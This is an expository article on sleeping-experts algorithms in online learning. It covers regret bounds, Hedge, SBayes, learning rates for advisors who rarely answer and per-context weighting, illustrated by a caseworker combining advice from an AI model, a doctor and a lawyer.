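# Sleeping experts: learning which advisor to trust in which domain

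## Advisors who are good at different things, and how a learner scores them

Sleeping-experts algorithms combine the advice of several advisors, some of whom answer only some of the questions. They belong to online learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm makes predictions one at a time and updates itself after each. An "expert" in this literature can be a person, a trained model or a one-line rule, and may give bad advice, so "advisor" describes it better.

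A caseworker at a charity answers letters from the public. One person asks whether two drugs are safe together, another whether a landlord may keep a deposit, and a third whether a shop has to exchange a faulty kettle. For each letter, the caseworker gets advice from a general AI model, a doctor and a lawyer, sends one reply, and later learns the right answer. After a few hundred letters, each advisor has a track record, and the caseworker needs a way to use those records to decide whose advice should count on the next letter.

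### The protocol, loss and regret

Online learning treats this as a repeated game. Each round has the same steps:

1. A question arrives and the advisors give their answers.
2. The learner (the algorithm or institution that combines the answers) commits to a decision.
3. The outcome becomes known.
4. The learner and each advisor incur a loss.
5. The learner updates its trust in the advisors.

Blum's *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning* introduces the same game with the example of predicting each day whether it will rain. The learner has no information of its own and sees only the advisors' yes-or-no predictions.

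A loss is a number that measures how wrong an advisor's answer is in one round, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. For yes-or-no answers, it can be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. If the advisors give probabilities, the loss can be calculated in several ways. A doctor who gives an 80% probability that a pair of drugs is safe has an absolute loss of 0.2 and a squared loss of 0.04 if the pair turns out to be safe.

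Step 4 assumes that the learner sees how every advisor would have done, including those whose advice it ignored. The caseworker does see this, because all three answers are on file when the truth comes out. But a spam filter may get user feedback only on the messages it let through, an example from Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi's foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019). Learners that get less feedback than step 4 assumes need different algorithms.

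The learner's total loss says little by itself, since a low total may only mean easy questions. The usual measure is regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a benchmark chosen in hindsight. With the best single advisor as the benchmark, regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t-\min_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{t,i},$$

where $\ell_t$ is the learner's loss in round $t$ and $\ell_{t,i}$ is the loss of advisor $i$. Only at the end does anyone know which advisor attains the minimum. A learner does well in this sense if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because its average loss then approaches or beats that of the best advisor. The idea goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. As Orabona recounts, Savage disliked the word "regret", which seemed to him "charged with emotion".

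Most statistical guarantees assume that future questions resemble past ones, typically that all of them are independent draws from one distribution. Guarantees on regret hold for every possible sequence of questions and answers, even one that an opponent picks to make the learner do badly. They don't need the assumption because regret compares the learner's loss with a benchmark's, and a run of hard letters raises both. Low regret therefore doesn't ensure good decisions. If all three advisors are wrong about a new drug, the caseworker will be wrong too but will incur no regret.

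### Multiplicative weights

Suppose for now that every advisor answers every question. A crude way to learn from their records is to drop each advisor at its first mistake and follow the majority of those left. If one of the $N$ advisors is never wrong, this learner makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, because each of its mistakes removes at least half of the remaining advisors. If every advisor is sometimes wrong, the learner eventually drops them all. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) instead keeps every advisor but gives less weight to those that have made mistakes. Each advisor starts with weight 1, the learner follows the side with more total weight, and each wrong answer multiplies an advisor's weight by a fixed factor below 1.

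The proof that this works takes a few lines, and it also makes clear why no statistics are necessary. Let the factor be one half. Whenever the learner errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the halving removes at least a quarter of the total. After $M$ mistakes by the learner the total is therefore at most $N(3/4)^M$. An advisor with $m$ mistakes still has weight $(1/2)^m$, and the total cannot be smaller than that. Putting the two together gives

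$$M\le 2.41\,(m+\log_2 N).$$

If the best of three advisors errs ten times, the learner errs at most 27 times. This bound follows from tracking the advisors' weights alone, so it holds regardless of where the questions come from or whether the advisors' errors are related.

Some factor like 2.41 is unavoidable for any learner whose choice is predictable. Orabona shows why with two advisors. An opponent who can foresee which one the learner will follow makes that advisor wrong and the other right in every round. The learner then loses all $T$ rounds, while the better advisor loses at most half of them. The learner can avoid this by drawing an advisor at random, with probabilities set by the weights, so that the opponent must fix the losses before the draw. If the decision is divisible, the learner can instead split it among the advisors. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic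 Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, give the example of a gambler who divides each race's stake among friends according to how well they have been doing.

Their algorithm, Hedge, is the standard form of multiplicative weights, the family of rules that multiply each advisor's weight by a factor depending on its latest loss. In round $t$ advisor $i$ receives the share $p_{t,i}$ of the decision, and its weight $w_{t,i}$ then changes:

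$$p_{t,i}=\frac{w_{t,i}}{\sum_j w_{t,j}},\qquad w_{t+1,i}=w_{t,i}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,i}}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how strongly one round's loss changes the weights. Suppose the three advisors start with equal weights, $\eta$ is 0.5, and on the first letter the AI model has a loss of 0.2, the doctor 0 and the lawyer 1. Their weights are then multiplied by 0.90, 1 and 0.61, respectively. On the second letter, the AI model has 36% of the decision, the doctor 40% and the lawyer 24%.

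A rate of 0.5 is far too jumpy for a long run of questions. For losses between 0 and 1, the choice $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$ guarantees, again for every sequence, that

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le\sqrt{2\,T\ln N},$$

where the expectation is over the learner's own random draws. For three advisors and 1,000 questions the rate comes to about 0.047, so that a plain mistake costs an advisor less than 5% of its weight. The regret is then at most 47, or just under five extra mistakes per hundred questions. Over 10,000 questions it falls to about one and a half per hundred. The number of advisors matters much less, since it enters only through its logarithm: with 1,000 advisors in place of three, the bound for 1,000 questions rises from 47 to 118.

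No algorithm can improve on this bound by much in the worst case. If the outcomes are fair coin flips and all the advisors guess, any learner will be wrong about half the time. But for large $N$ and $T$, the luckiest of the $N$ advisors beats the average by about $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$, which is half the bound. The learner can do better in easier cases. Freund and Schapire show that if the learner knows beforehand that the best advisor's total loss will not exceed some $L$, a suitable rate keeps the regret below $\sqrt{2L\ln N}+\ln N$. With three advisors and at most ten mistakes by the best one, the regret is less than six, however many questions there are.

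### Why the best single advisor is a low bar

All of this measures the learner against one advisor followed on every question, and for the caseworker that is not much to aim at. Here are some invented error counts for 300 letters:

| | 100 medical | 100 legal | 100 other | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Doctor | 5 | 50 | 40 | 95 |
| Lawyer | 50 | 5 | 40 | 95 |

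The AI model is the best single advisor by a wide margin. A caseworker who follows it on every letter has zero regret and sends 50 wrong replies. A caseworker who follows the doctor on medicine, the lawyer on law and the AI model on the rest sends 20. The guarantee for multiplicative weights is consistent with 50 wrong replies and does not ensure a number close to 20. Worse, the better the algorithm is at finding the best overall advisor, the less weight it gives the doctor on medical letters, where the doctor's advice is best.

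Statisticians face the same problem with prediction models. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026) note in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* that a predictor can be accurate overall but do badly on particular groups of cases, and that the best predictor for one group may do poorly on another. A learner that has to do well on every group usually has to combine the available predictors, in different ways for different cases, rather than pick one.

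### Specialists and contexts

One remedy is to let advisors abstain. In *Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms*, Blum (1997) studied how to predict the time and place of calendar meetings, and called an advisor a "specialist" if it may abstain on questions outside its specialty. In the same year, Freund, Schapire and colleagues built abstention into the general protocol in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*. They showed how to convert a large family of algorithms for advisors that always predict into algorithms for specialists. They call a specialist awake in rounds when it makes a prediction and asleep in rounds when it does not, which gave the field its name.

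Specialists can be very small. One of Blum's makes predictions only for meetings with graduate students, and predicts whatever happened most often at the last five. Freund and colleagues consider sorting news articles into politics, sport or weather, where a specialist might be a single word, used to make predictions only for articles containing it. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) uses the same set-up with larger advisors to combine temperature forecasts.

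When advisors can abstain, their total mistakes are no longer a fair standard for the learner. A doctor who answers only one of 300 letters, and gets it right, has a perfect record, but it would be absurd to expect the learner to match that record over all 300. Freund and colleagues note that comparing the learner with the best single advisor stops making sense once it is possible that no advisor is awake in every round. The natural fix is to compare the learner with each advisor only over the rounds in which that advisor was awake. Algorithms built for this setting determine how to update the weights while some advisors are asleep.

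The protocol doesn't specify why an advisor is asleep. The doctor may decline to answer or be on holiday, or the charity may have a policy of not sending tenancy letters to doctors. In Freund and colleagues' version, an opponent picks who is awake in each round, so their guarantees cover all of these cases. The reason matters a good deal in practice, because a doctor who comments on tenancy law instead of declining will lose weight for it, and if each advisor has only one weight, the loss carries over to the medical letters.

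The learner can guard against this by sorting the questions itself into contexts. A context is a class of questions, such as medical ones, that the learner can recognise before the answer is known. The learner can then keep a separate weight for each advisor in each context. The general AI model enters the pool as several specialists, one awake on medical letters, another on legal ones, and so on, so it can earn trust on medical letters without also gaining it on legal ones. Contexts may overlap. A letter about a botched operation is both medical and legal, so specialists of both kinds are awake, and the learner still has to produce one reply.

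### Who ends up deciding

So far the only concern has been the quality of the decisions. Trust by domain also changes who makes them. An advisor's influence share is the fraction of total decision weight that it holds across all questions. In the notation above it is the average of $p_{t,i}$ over the rounds, with a zero for every round in which the advisor was asleep, and with an advisor's separate weights for different contexts added together. Writing $s_i$ for these shares, the effective number of advisors is

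$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

Economists measure market concentration with the same sum of squares. Advisors with shares of 50%, 25% and 25% give $1/(0.25+0.0625+0.0625)$, or about 2.7 effective advisors out of three. The figure is 1 when a single advisor decides everything.

In the table of letters, switching from one overall favourite to a favourite for each subject improves both measures. Errors fall from 50 to 20, and the effective number of advisors rises from 1 to 3. But few errors and a high effective number don't always go together. If the AI model had made only three errors in medicine and three in law, trust by domain would have picked it for all three subjects, and the effective number would have stayed at 1. A charity that drew one of its three advisors at random for each letter would also reach an effective number of 3, but on the original counts it would expect 80 wrong replies.

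There are therefore two separate questions to answer. The first is whether trusting advisors by domain leads to better decisions than using a single ranking of them. Theorems about regret and trials on real questions both bear directly on this. The second is whether trusting advisors by domain spreads influence among more of them. That depends on which advisors are best in which domains and how many questions come from each domain, and a regret bound doesn't measure either.

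## How algorithms combine advisors who may abstain

Hedge updates every advisor's weight after every question. If advisors can abstain, the learner also has to decide how to update the weight of an advisor who gave no answer, and the two obvious choices both fail. If silence counts as a mistake, the doctor loses trust with each tenancy letter. If it counts as a loss of zero, abstaining becomes the best way to keep trust. For example, if each wrong answer halves an advisor's weight, a doctor who answers 100 letters and gets five wrong ends up with a weight of 1/32, while an advisor who has never answered a letter still has a weight of 1. If both answer the next letter, the untested advisor counts for 32 times as much as the doctor.

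### Freezing the weights of sleeping advisors

Freund and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each advisor only with those who answered the same question. In each round, only the awake advisors contribute to the forecast, and sleeping advisors keep their weights. The learner adjusts the awake advisors' weights relative to one another, then rescales them to the same total as before, so the group loses no weight by answering.

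Their simplest algorithm, SBayes, handles yes-or-no questions on which each advisor gives a probability of "yes". It uses the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. If the answer is yes, a forecast of 0.9 has a log loss of 0.11, a forecast of 0.6 has 0.51, and a forecast of 0.1 has 2.30.

Let $E_t$ be the set of advisors awake in round $t$, $x_{t,i}$ the forecast of advisor $i$, and $w_{t,i}$ its weight. The weights start at $1/N$ and always sum to 1 over all $N$ advisors, awake or not. The learner's forecast is the weighted average over the awake ones:

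$$\hat y_t=\frac{\sum_{i\in E_t}w_{t,i}\,x_{t,i}}{\sum_{i\in E_t}w_{t,i}}.$$

Once the outcome $y_t$ is out (1 for yes, 0 for no), the weight of each awake advisor becomes

$$w_{t+1,i}=\begin{cases}w_{t,i}\,\dfrac{x_{t,i}}{\hat y_t}&\text{if }y_t=1,\\[2ex] w_{t,i}\,\dfrac{1-x_{t,i}}{1-\hat y_t}&\text{if }y_t=0,\end{cases}$$

and the weight of each sleeping advisor stays the same. Dividing by the learner's own forecast takes care of the rescaling. When every advisor is awake, this is Bayes' rule, with the weights as posterior probabilities. Freund and colleagues treat them as plain numbers, because they make no assumption that anything is random.

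Suppose the caseworker's first letter asks whether two drugs are safe together. The AI model gives a probability of 0.9, the doctor gives 0.6, and the lawyer abstains. The drugs turn out to be safe. The second letter asks whether a patient can get compensation for a botched operation. The AI model abstains, the doctor gives 0.3, and the lawyer gives 0.8. The claim succeeds.

| | AI model | Doctor | Lawyer | Learner's forecast |
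|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | |
| Forecast, letter 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | asleep | 0.75 |
| Weight after letter 1 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.333 | |
| Forecast, letter 2 | asleep | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.578 |
| Weight after letter 2 | 0.400 | 0.138 | 0.462 | |

On the first letter, the AI model and the doctor have equal weights, so the forecast is the midpoint, 0.75. The AI model's weight is then multiplied by 0.9/0.75, or 1.2, and the doctor's by 0.6/0.75, or 0.8. Their combined weight stays at two thirds. On the second letter, the doctor and the lawyer have a combined weight of 0.6, and the forecast is $(0.267\times0.3+0.333\times0.8)/0.6$, or 0.578. All the weight the doctor loses on this letter goes to the lawyer, because the AI model abstained.

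An advisor gains weight by doing better than the learner's combined forecast and loses weight by doing worse. If the doctor is the only one awake, the combined forecast is the doctor's own, so the doctor's weight doesn't change even if the forecast was badly wrong. SBayes therefore cannot detect an unreliable doctor if nobody else ever answers medical letters. Because SBayes uses log loss, an advisor who gives a probability of 0 to something that then happens drops to weight 0 and never recovers.

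### Why the regret stays small

The guarantee for SBayes compares the learner with any fixed division of trust among the advisors. Let $u$ be such a division, with $u_i$ the share of advisor $i$ and $u(E_t)$ the combined share of those awake in round $t$. The proof needs a measure of how far the learner's weights are from $u$, and the natural one is the relative entropy,

$$\mathrm{RE}(u\,\|\,w)=\sum_i u_i\ln\frac{u_i}{w_i},$$

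which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Freund and colleagues prove that for every sequence of awake sets, forecasts and outcomes,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(E_t)\,L(\hat y_t,y_t)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i\in E_t}u_i\,L(x_{t,i},y_t)+\mathrm{RE}(u\,\|\,w_1),$$

where $L$ is the log loss.

The idea is to track how much closer to $u$ the weights move in one round. Only the weights change, so

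$$\mathrm{RE}(u\,\|\,w_t)-\mathrm{RE}(u\,\|\,w_{t+1})=\sum_i u_i\ln\frac{w_{t+1,i}}{w_{t,i}}.$$

Sleeping advisors contribute nothing to this sum, because their weights stay the same and $\ln 1=0$. If the outcome is yes, an awake advisor contributes $u_i\ln(x_{t,i}/\hat y_t)$, which is $u_i$ times the learner's log loss minus the advisor's. The same is true if the outcome is no. The sum is therefore equal to

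$$u(E_t)\,L(\hat y_t,y_t)-\sum_{i\in E_t}u_i\,L(x_{t,i},y_t).$$

When we sum over all rounds, the intermediate terms on the left cancel and leave $\mathrm{RE}(u\,\|\,w_1)-\mathrm{RE}(u\,\|\,w_{T+1})$. This is at most $\mathrm{RE}(u\,\|\,w_1)$ because relative entropy is never negative, and rearranging gives the theorem.

Putting all of $u$'s weight on the doctor gives a guarantee against the doctor alone. Then $u(E_t)$ is 1 when the doctor is awake and 0 otherwise, so the rounds when the doctor is asleep drop out of both sums. The relative entropy is $\ln N$, because the doctor's starting weight is $1/N$. So the learner's total log loss over the doctor's awake rounds exceeds the doctor's by at most $\ln N$, and the same holds for every other advisor at once.

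With three advisors, the bound is 1.10, whether the doctor answers ten letters or ten thousand. In the worked example, the learner's regret after two letters is 0.18 against the AI model, −0.88 against the doctor and 0.33 against the lawyer. Each of these numbers equals the logarithm of the ratio of the advisor's final weight to its starting weight. The bound holds because the learner can only have a large regret against an advisor whose weight has grown a lot, and no weight can grow from $1/N$ to more than 1.

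### Many advisors built from a few specialists

The general form of the theorem, with trust spread over several advisors, also applies to specialists that take turns. Suppose that $k$ of the $N$ specialists take turns, with exactly one of them awake in each round. If each of the $k$ gets a share of $1/k$, the theorem implies that the learner's total log loss exceeds their combined loss by at most $k\ln(N/k)$. The learner doesn't have to know which $k$ they are.

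Freund and colleagues use this to replace very large pools of advisors with small ones. In one example, the learner predicts the next digit in a string of zeros and ones from the five digits before it. There are 32 patterns of five digits, and a prediction rule chooses 0 or 1 for each, so there are $2^{32}$ rules, more than four billion. Running an ordinary algorithm with one advisor per rule is infeasible. Instead, they create 64 specialists, one for each combination of a pattern and a prediction. A specialist wakes only when its pattern has just occurred, so only two are awake at a time. The guarantee against the best of the four billion rules is exactly the same as if the learner had kept a weight for each rule.

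They apply the same trick to advisors whose quality changes. For example, an AI model might be the best advisor until an update makes it worse. For each advisor and each possible stretch of rounds, they create a specialist that repeats the advisor's forecasts during that stretch and sleeps the rest of the time. A benchmark that follows one advisor in each of $k$ stretches corresponds to $k$ specialists taking turns. The extra log loss relative to the best such benchmark is at most about $k\ln(N/k)+2k\ln T$. There is no limit to the number of specialists, but their weights can be added up in groups, so the computer stores only one number per advisor. An earlier algorithm by Herbster and Warmuth has a slightly better bound but needs estimates of $k$ and $T$ in advance.

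### Filling in the missing forecast

A second derivation of the same algorithm needs no new proof. It treats a sleeping advisor as if it had made the same forecast as the learner. The two then have the same loss, so the round adds nothing to the learner's regret against that advisor. Ordinary regret over all $T$ rounds therefore equals regret over the rounds when the advisor is awake, and any algorithm with a guarantee for advisors who always answer also gives a guarantee for advisors who may abstain. Sun and colleagues trace the general version of this argument to a 2009 paper by Alexey Chernov and Vladimir Vovk.

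It looks circular, since the learner's forecast now depends on advisors whose forecasts are copies of it. But the circle closes. In the second letter of the example, the AI model is asleep with a weight of 0.4. The learner's forecast has to satisfy

$$\hat y=0.4\,\hat y+0.267\times0.3+0.333\times0.8,$$

and the solution is 0.578, as before. In general, the only forecast consistent with its own copies is the weighted average of the awake advisors. Bayes' rule then multiplies the weight of each sleeping advisor by $\hat y/\hat y=1$. So freezing the weights of sleeping advisors and filling in their forecasts are the same thing under log loss.

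For other losses, the two approaches lead to slightly different algorithms. With Hedge, filling in means charging each sleeping advisor the learner's own loss. An advisor's weight then depends only on the learner's regret against it so far:

$$w_{t,i}\propto e^{\,\eta R_{t-1,i}},$$

where $R_{t-1,i}$ is the per-advisor regret up to the previous round. This is an easy rule to explain to the people who have to live with it. The more an advisor would have improved on the decisions actually taken, on the questions it answered, the more say it gets.

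### Losses other than the log loss

Most decisions don't come with a log loss. The caseworker's reply may be right or wrong, or there may be a cost in pounds. Freund and colleagues give a general recipe for converting algorithms that expect every advisor to answer:

1. Take the weights of the awake advisors and rescale them to sum to 1.
2. Forecast and update as if these were the only advisors.
3. Scale the new weights back to the total that the group had before, and leave everyone else's alone.

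The recipe works for any algorithm whose guarantee is proved using relative entropy, as the one for Bayes' rule is. In each round, the relative entropy from every benchmark $u$ to the weights must fall by at least $a$ times the learner's loss minus $b$ times the benchmark's, for positive constants $a$ and $b$. Because step 3 preserves the awake group's total weight, each awake advisor's weight changes by the same ratio as if the sleeping advisors didn't exist, so the inequality still holds. Over the rounds when a given advisor is awake, the learner's total loss is then at most $b/a$ times that advisor's, plus $(\ln N)/a$.

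For log loss, both constants are 1, but for absolute loss they depend on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, the learner's expected number of mistakes is at most 1.026 times the advisor's, plus 11.3 if there are three advisors. If the doctor answers 100 letters and makes five mistakes, the learner's expected number of mistakes on those letters is at most about 16.

These constants have to be worked out afresh for each loss function. Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2012), in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, give a single rule that covers every convex loss between 0 and some limit $L$. ("Convex" means that the loss of an averaged forecast is never more than the average of the losses.) They call it the specialist aggregation rule. The forecast is again the weighted average over awake advisors, and the weight of an awake advisor with loss $\ell_{t,i}$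 becomes

$$w_{t+1,i}=w_{t,i}\,e^{-\eta\ell_{t,i}}\;\frac{\sum_{j\in E_t}w_{t,j}}{\sum_{j\in E_t}w_{t,j}\,e^{-\eta\ell_{t,j}}}.$$

This is Hedge among the awake advisors, with the fraction keeping their total constant. The proof follows the same pattern as for SBayes, except that the learner's loss no longer matches the change in weights exactly. By a standard inequality known as Hoeffding's lemma, the mismatch is at most $\eta L^2/8$ per round. If advisor $i$ is awake in $T_i$ rounds, adding these up gives

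$$R_{T,i}\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta L^2T_i}{8}.$$

Since $T_i$ cannot exceed $T$, the rate $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/(L^2T)}$ keeps the regret against every advisor below

$$L\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln N}.$$

Devaine and colleagues compared this rule with the one that fills in losses for sleeping advisors. The two were often about equally accurate, but the weights they assigned had little in common. So a charity that cares how much influence each advisor gets can't judge that from accuracy alone, and would have to look at the weights its chosen rule produces.

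Both rules compete with the best single advisor, but sometimes a mixture is better than any of its members. If one forecaster of electricity demand is always 10 units too high and another is always 10 too low, their average is exactly right. To compete with the best fixed mixture, Devaine and colleagues replace each advisor's loss with a measure of which way it would have pulled the combined forecast, which for squared loss is $2(\hat y_t-y_t)\,x_{t,i}$. If the combined forecast was too high, the advisors with the lowest forecasts gain the most weight, even if they were further from the truth. The regret against every fixed mixture then grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. When some of a mixture's members are asleep, the comparison uses only the awake members and weights the round by their combined share of the mixture.

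### Advisors who are seldom awake

The regret bound for the specialist aggregation rule depends on the total number of rounds, so it is weak for advisors who rarely answer, the ones the method is meant to help. Suppose there are 10 advisors and 10,000 questions, with losses between 0 and 1, and one advisor, a specialist in a rare disease, answers only 100 of the questions. The bound is $\sqrt{5{,}000\times\ln 10}$, or about 107. But regret over 100 questions can't exceed 100, so the bound gives no information.

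The longer form of the bound, which includes $T_i$, shows the problem more clearly. With the learning rate tuned for 10,000 rounds, 0.043, the two terms for the rare-disease specialist are 53.7 and 0.5. The regret could therefore be as high as 54, nearly all of it from learning too slowly, because 100 questions are not enough for the specialist to build up much weight. No single rate suits both this specialist and an advisor who answers all 10,000 questions. A rate of 0.43 would lower the specialist's bound to 11 but raise the other advisor's from 107 to 542.

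Blum and Mansour, in *From External to Internal Regret*, get around this by allowing separate rates. In the version for sleeping advisors, advisor $i$ has its own rate $\eta_i$, and after each round in which it is awake its weight is multiplied by

$$\exp\!\left(\eta_i\left(e^{-\eta_i}\,\hat\ell_t-\ell_{t,i}\right)\right),$$

where $\hat\ell_t$ is the learner's loss. The factor $e^{-\eta_i}$ is slightly below 1, so an advisor has to do a little better than the learner to gain weight. One who merely matches the learner slowly loses it. The learner divides its decision among the awake advisors in proportion to $(1-e^{-\eta_i})\,w_{t,i}$.

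With these two adjustments, the total weight never increases. The factor above is at most $1+(1-e^{-\eta_i})(\hat\ell_t-\ell_{t,i})$. The total therefore grows by at most the sum of $w_{t,i}(1-e^{-\eta_i})(\hat\ell_t-\ell_{t,i})$ over the awake advisors, and this sum is zero because $\hat\ell_t$ is the average of their losses with exactly those proportions. If the weights start at $1/N$, none can ever exceed 1, and it follows that

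$$R_{T,i}\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta_i}+\eta_i T_i.$$

Each advisor's bound now contains only its own rate and awake rounds. If the learner knows $T_i$ beforehand, it can choose $\eta_i=\sqrt{\ln N/T_i}$ and keep the regret below $2\sqrt{T_i\ln N}$. Blum and Mansour state the result without constants, as regret of order $\sqrt{T_i\ln N}+\ln N$. For the rare-disease specialist, $\sqrt{T_i\ln N}$ is about 15, so the regret is guaranteed to stay below about 30 out of a possible 100.

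An advisor's share of the learner's trust depends on $1-e^{-\eta_i}$ as well as its weight, so of two advisors with equal weights, the one with the higher rate has more influence. In this example, when the rare-disease specialist and an advisor who answers everything first advise on the same case, and both still have their starting weights, the specialist gets about nine times the other's share. Giving an untested specialist this much influence makes sense because the learner will have only 100 chances to benefit from it, and would use up many of them if it started cautiously.

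Blum and Mansour's own formulation goes beyond awake and asleep by separating the advisors from "time-selection functions", which give each round a number from 0 (the round doesn't count) to 1 (it counts fully). Values in between can reflect an advisor's confidence. If a doctor is only half sure that a letter is a medical matter, the round can count for half, both in the update and in the regret. With $N$ advisors and $M$ such functions, the learner keeps a weight for each combination and competes with every advisor on every function's selection of rounds. The functions can also mark contexts, such as all medical letters, which leads to the guarantees for pairs of advisor and context in the next section.

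Their most refined bound also replaces the number of rounds with the best advisor's loss. The regret on the rounds that a function selects is of order $\sqrt{L^*\ln(NM)}+\ln(NM)$, where $L^*$ is the total loss of the best advisor on those rounds. If some advisor hardly ever errs on those rounds, the regret is small even if the function selects many rounds.

### Learning rates that set themselves

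In practice, the learner rarely knows how many questions an advisor will answer, but it can sometimes use part of the data to estimate this. Sun and colleagues describe a method by Tosh and Hsu that learns from a fixed sample and uses half of it to estimate how often each group of cases occurs. A charity that handles letters as they arrive can't do this.

A more economical method is to let each advisor's rate depend on its record so far. In the version analysed by Sun and colleagues, the rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of questions the advisor has answered. A newcomer's weight moves quickly at first, then more and more slowly. Each time a rate changes from $\eta$ to $\eta'$, the learner raises the advisor's weight to the power $\eta'/\eta$, which expresses the same record at the new rate. The resulting regret is of order

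$$\sqrt{T_i\,(\ln N+\ln\ln T)}.$$

Not knowing $T_i$ adds the term $\ln\ln T$, which is only 2.2 for 10,000 rounds. The bound's growth rate is about as good as possible, since $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ is unavoidable even when every advisor is awake. But with the constants that Sun and colleagues prove, the bound for the rare-disease specialist is 102, so it is as uninformative as the one for a single rate.

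In *Online Learning for Changing Environments using Coin Betting*, Jun, Orabona and colleagues (2017) do better here with an algorithm that has no learning rate. Each advisor has an imaginary gambler who starts with £1. Whenever the advisor is awake, its gambler bets on a coin whose outcome is the learner's loss minus the advisor's, a number between −1 and 1. The gambler stakes a fraction of their current wealth equal to the sum of the past outcomes divided by the number of awake rounds, including the present one. If the advisor has beaten the learner by 0.2 on average over nine letters, the gambler stakes 18% on the tenth. The learner then divides its decision among the awake advisors in proportion to the stakes. An advisor with a negative stake gets no share, and until its stake turns positive again, its gambler ignores rounds in which the advisor does worse than the learner.

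The argument has two halves. First, the gamblers as a group can't make money. The learner's loss is the average of the advisors' losses, weighted by the stakes, so what some gamblers win others lose. With $N$ gamblers, none can ever have more than £$N$. But anyone who bets in this way on a coin that keeps favouring one side gets rich exponentially fast. If the outcomes add up to $G$ over $T_i$ awake rounds, the gambler's wealth is at least about $e^{G^2/(2T_i)}$, divided by a small multiple of $\sqrt{T_i}$. So $G$ can't be large, and neither can the regret, which is at most $G$. For a single advisor, Jun and colleagues' bound is

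$$R_{T,i}\le\sqrt{2\,T_i\left(\ln N+\tfrac12\ln T+2\right)}.$$

For the rare-disease specialist, this bound is 42. It would be 36 if the last step of the proof did not replace $\ln T_i$ with the larger $\ln T$. The learner does not need to know in advance how often any advisor will be awake.

Here are the bounds for the same example, with 10 advisors, 10,000 rounds and losses between 0 and 1:

| Method | Advisor awake in 100 rounds | Advisor awake in all 10,000 |
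|---|---|---|
| Specialist aggregation rule, one rate | 107 | 107 |
| Blum and Mansour, awake rounds known in advance | 30 | 303 |
| Jun and colleagues, coin betting | 42 | 422 |
| Sun and colleagues, self-tuned rates | 102 | 1,005 |

The methods with stronger guarantees for rarely awake advisors have weaker ones for an advisor who answers every question, though some of that gap comes from loose constants in the proofs. Even so, a regret bound of 422 over 10,000 questions allows only about four extra mistakes per hundred. A bound of 107 over 100 questions guarantees nothing, because the algorithm can make at most 100 mistakes.

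### Second-order bounds

All of these bounds charge the learner for every round in which an advisor is awake, including rounds in which the learner and the advisor had the same loss. Second-order methods charge only for differences. In 2014, Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven introduced an algorithm called Adapt-ML-Prod, in which each advisor's rate depends on

$$V_i=\sum_{t:\,i\in E_t}\left(\hat\ell_t-\ell_{t,i}\right)^2,$$

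the sum so far of the squared differences between the learner's loss and the advisor's. The weight of an awake advisor is multiplied by $1+\eta_i(\hat\ell_t-\ell_{t,i})$, and its rate falls as $V_i$ grows. Sun and colleagues slightly tighten the analysis. With $K=\sqrt{\ln N+\ln(1+\frac12\ln(1+T))}$, their bound is

$$R_{T,i}\le 4K\sqrt{1+V_i}+4K^2+2\ln N.$$

In the example, $K$ is about 2. For an advisor who is awake in all 10,000 rounds and whose losses typically differ from the learner's by 0.1, $V_i$ is 100 and the second-order bound is 101. The coin-betting bound for the same advisor is 422. For an advisor awake in only 100 rounds, the fixed terms make the second-order bound too large to be useful.

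The benefit can be much larger when one advisor is clearly the best. The bound is loosely $R\le C\sqrt{V}+C^2$. If $V$ is never more than $\gamma$ times the regret, then $R\le C\sqrt{\gamma R}+C^2$, which implies $R\le(\gamma+2)\,C^2$. The regret practically stops growing, because $C$ depends on the number of rounds only through $\ln\ln T$. Sun and colleagues show that a condition of this kind holds on average if the questions are drawn independently from one source and the best advisor beats each of the others by a fixed margin on every type of question. With a margin of 0.2, $\gamma$ is 5. The learner doesn't need to know whether the condition holds. If it fails, the regret still grows no faster than the square root of the number of awake rounds, up to the same slowly growing factor.

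The differences between these bounds may matter less than they appear to when choosing a method. The bounds are guarantees for the worst possible sequence of questions, and real sequences are usually easier. When Devaine and colleagues compared Blum and Mansour's separate rates with a simpler rule that uses a single rate, they found that the two performed equally well and kept the simpler one.

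## Guarantees for each context separately

The learner can enter every advisor, not just the AI model, as several specialists, one for each context. Each specialist is awake only for questions in its context. Any algorithm with a guarantee for each specialist therefore has a guarantee for each advisor in each context.

### Which pairs vote

Suppose the caseworker uses three contexts: medical, legal and consumer. With three advisors, that makes nine pairs. The doctor's legal pair repeats whatever the doctor advises on legal letters and sleeps through the rest. If the doctor declines to answer a letter, all of the doctor's pairs sleep. After a few hundred letters, the weights might look like this:

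| | Medical | Legal | Consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Doctor | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Lawyer | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The next letter is about compensation for a botched operation. It is both medical and legal, so six pairs are awake and the three consumer pairs are asleep. The awake weights add up to 0.60. The AI model has 0.18 of this, which gives it 30% of the decision. The doctor has 37% and the lawyer 33%. If the letter were purely medical, only the first column would count, and the doctor would have 63%.

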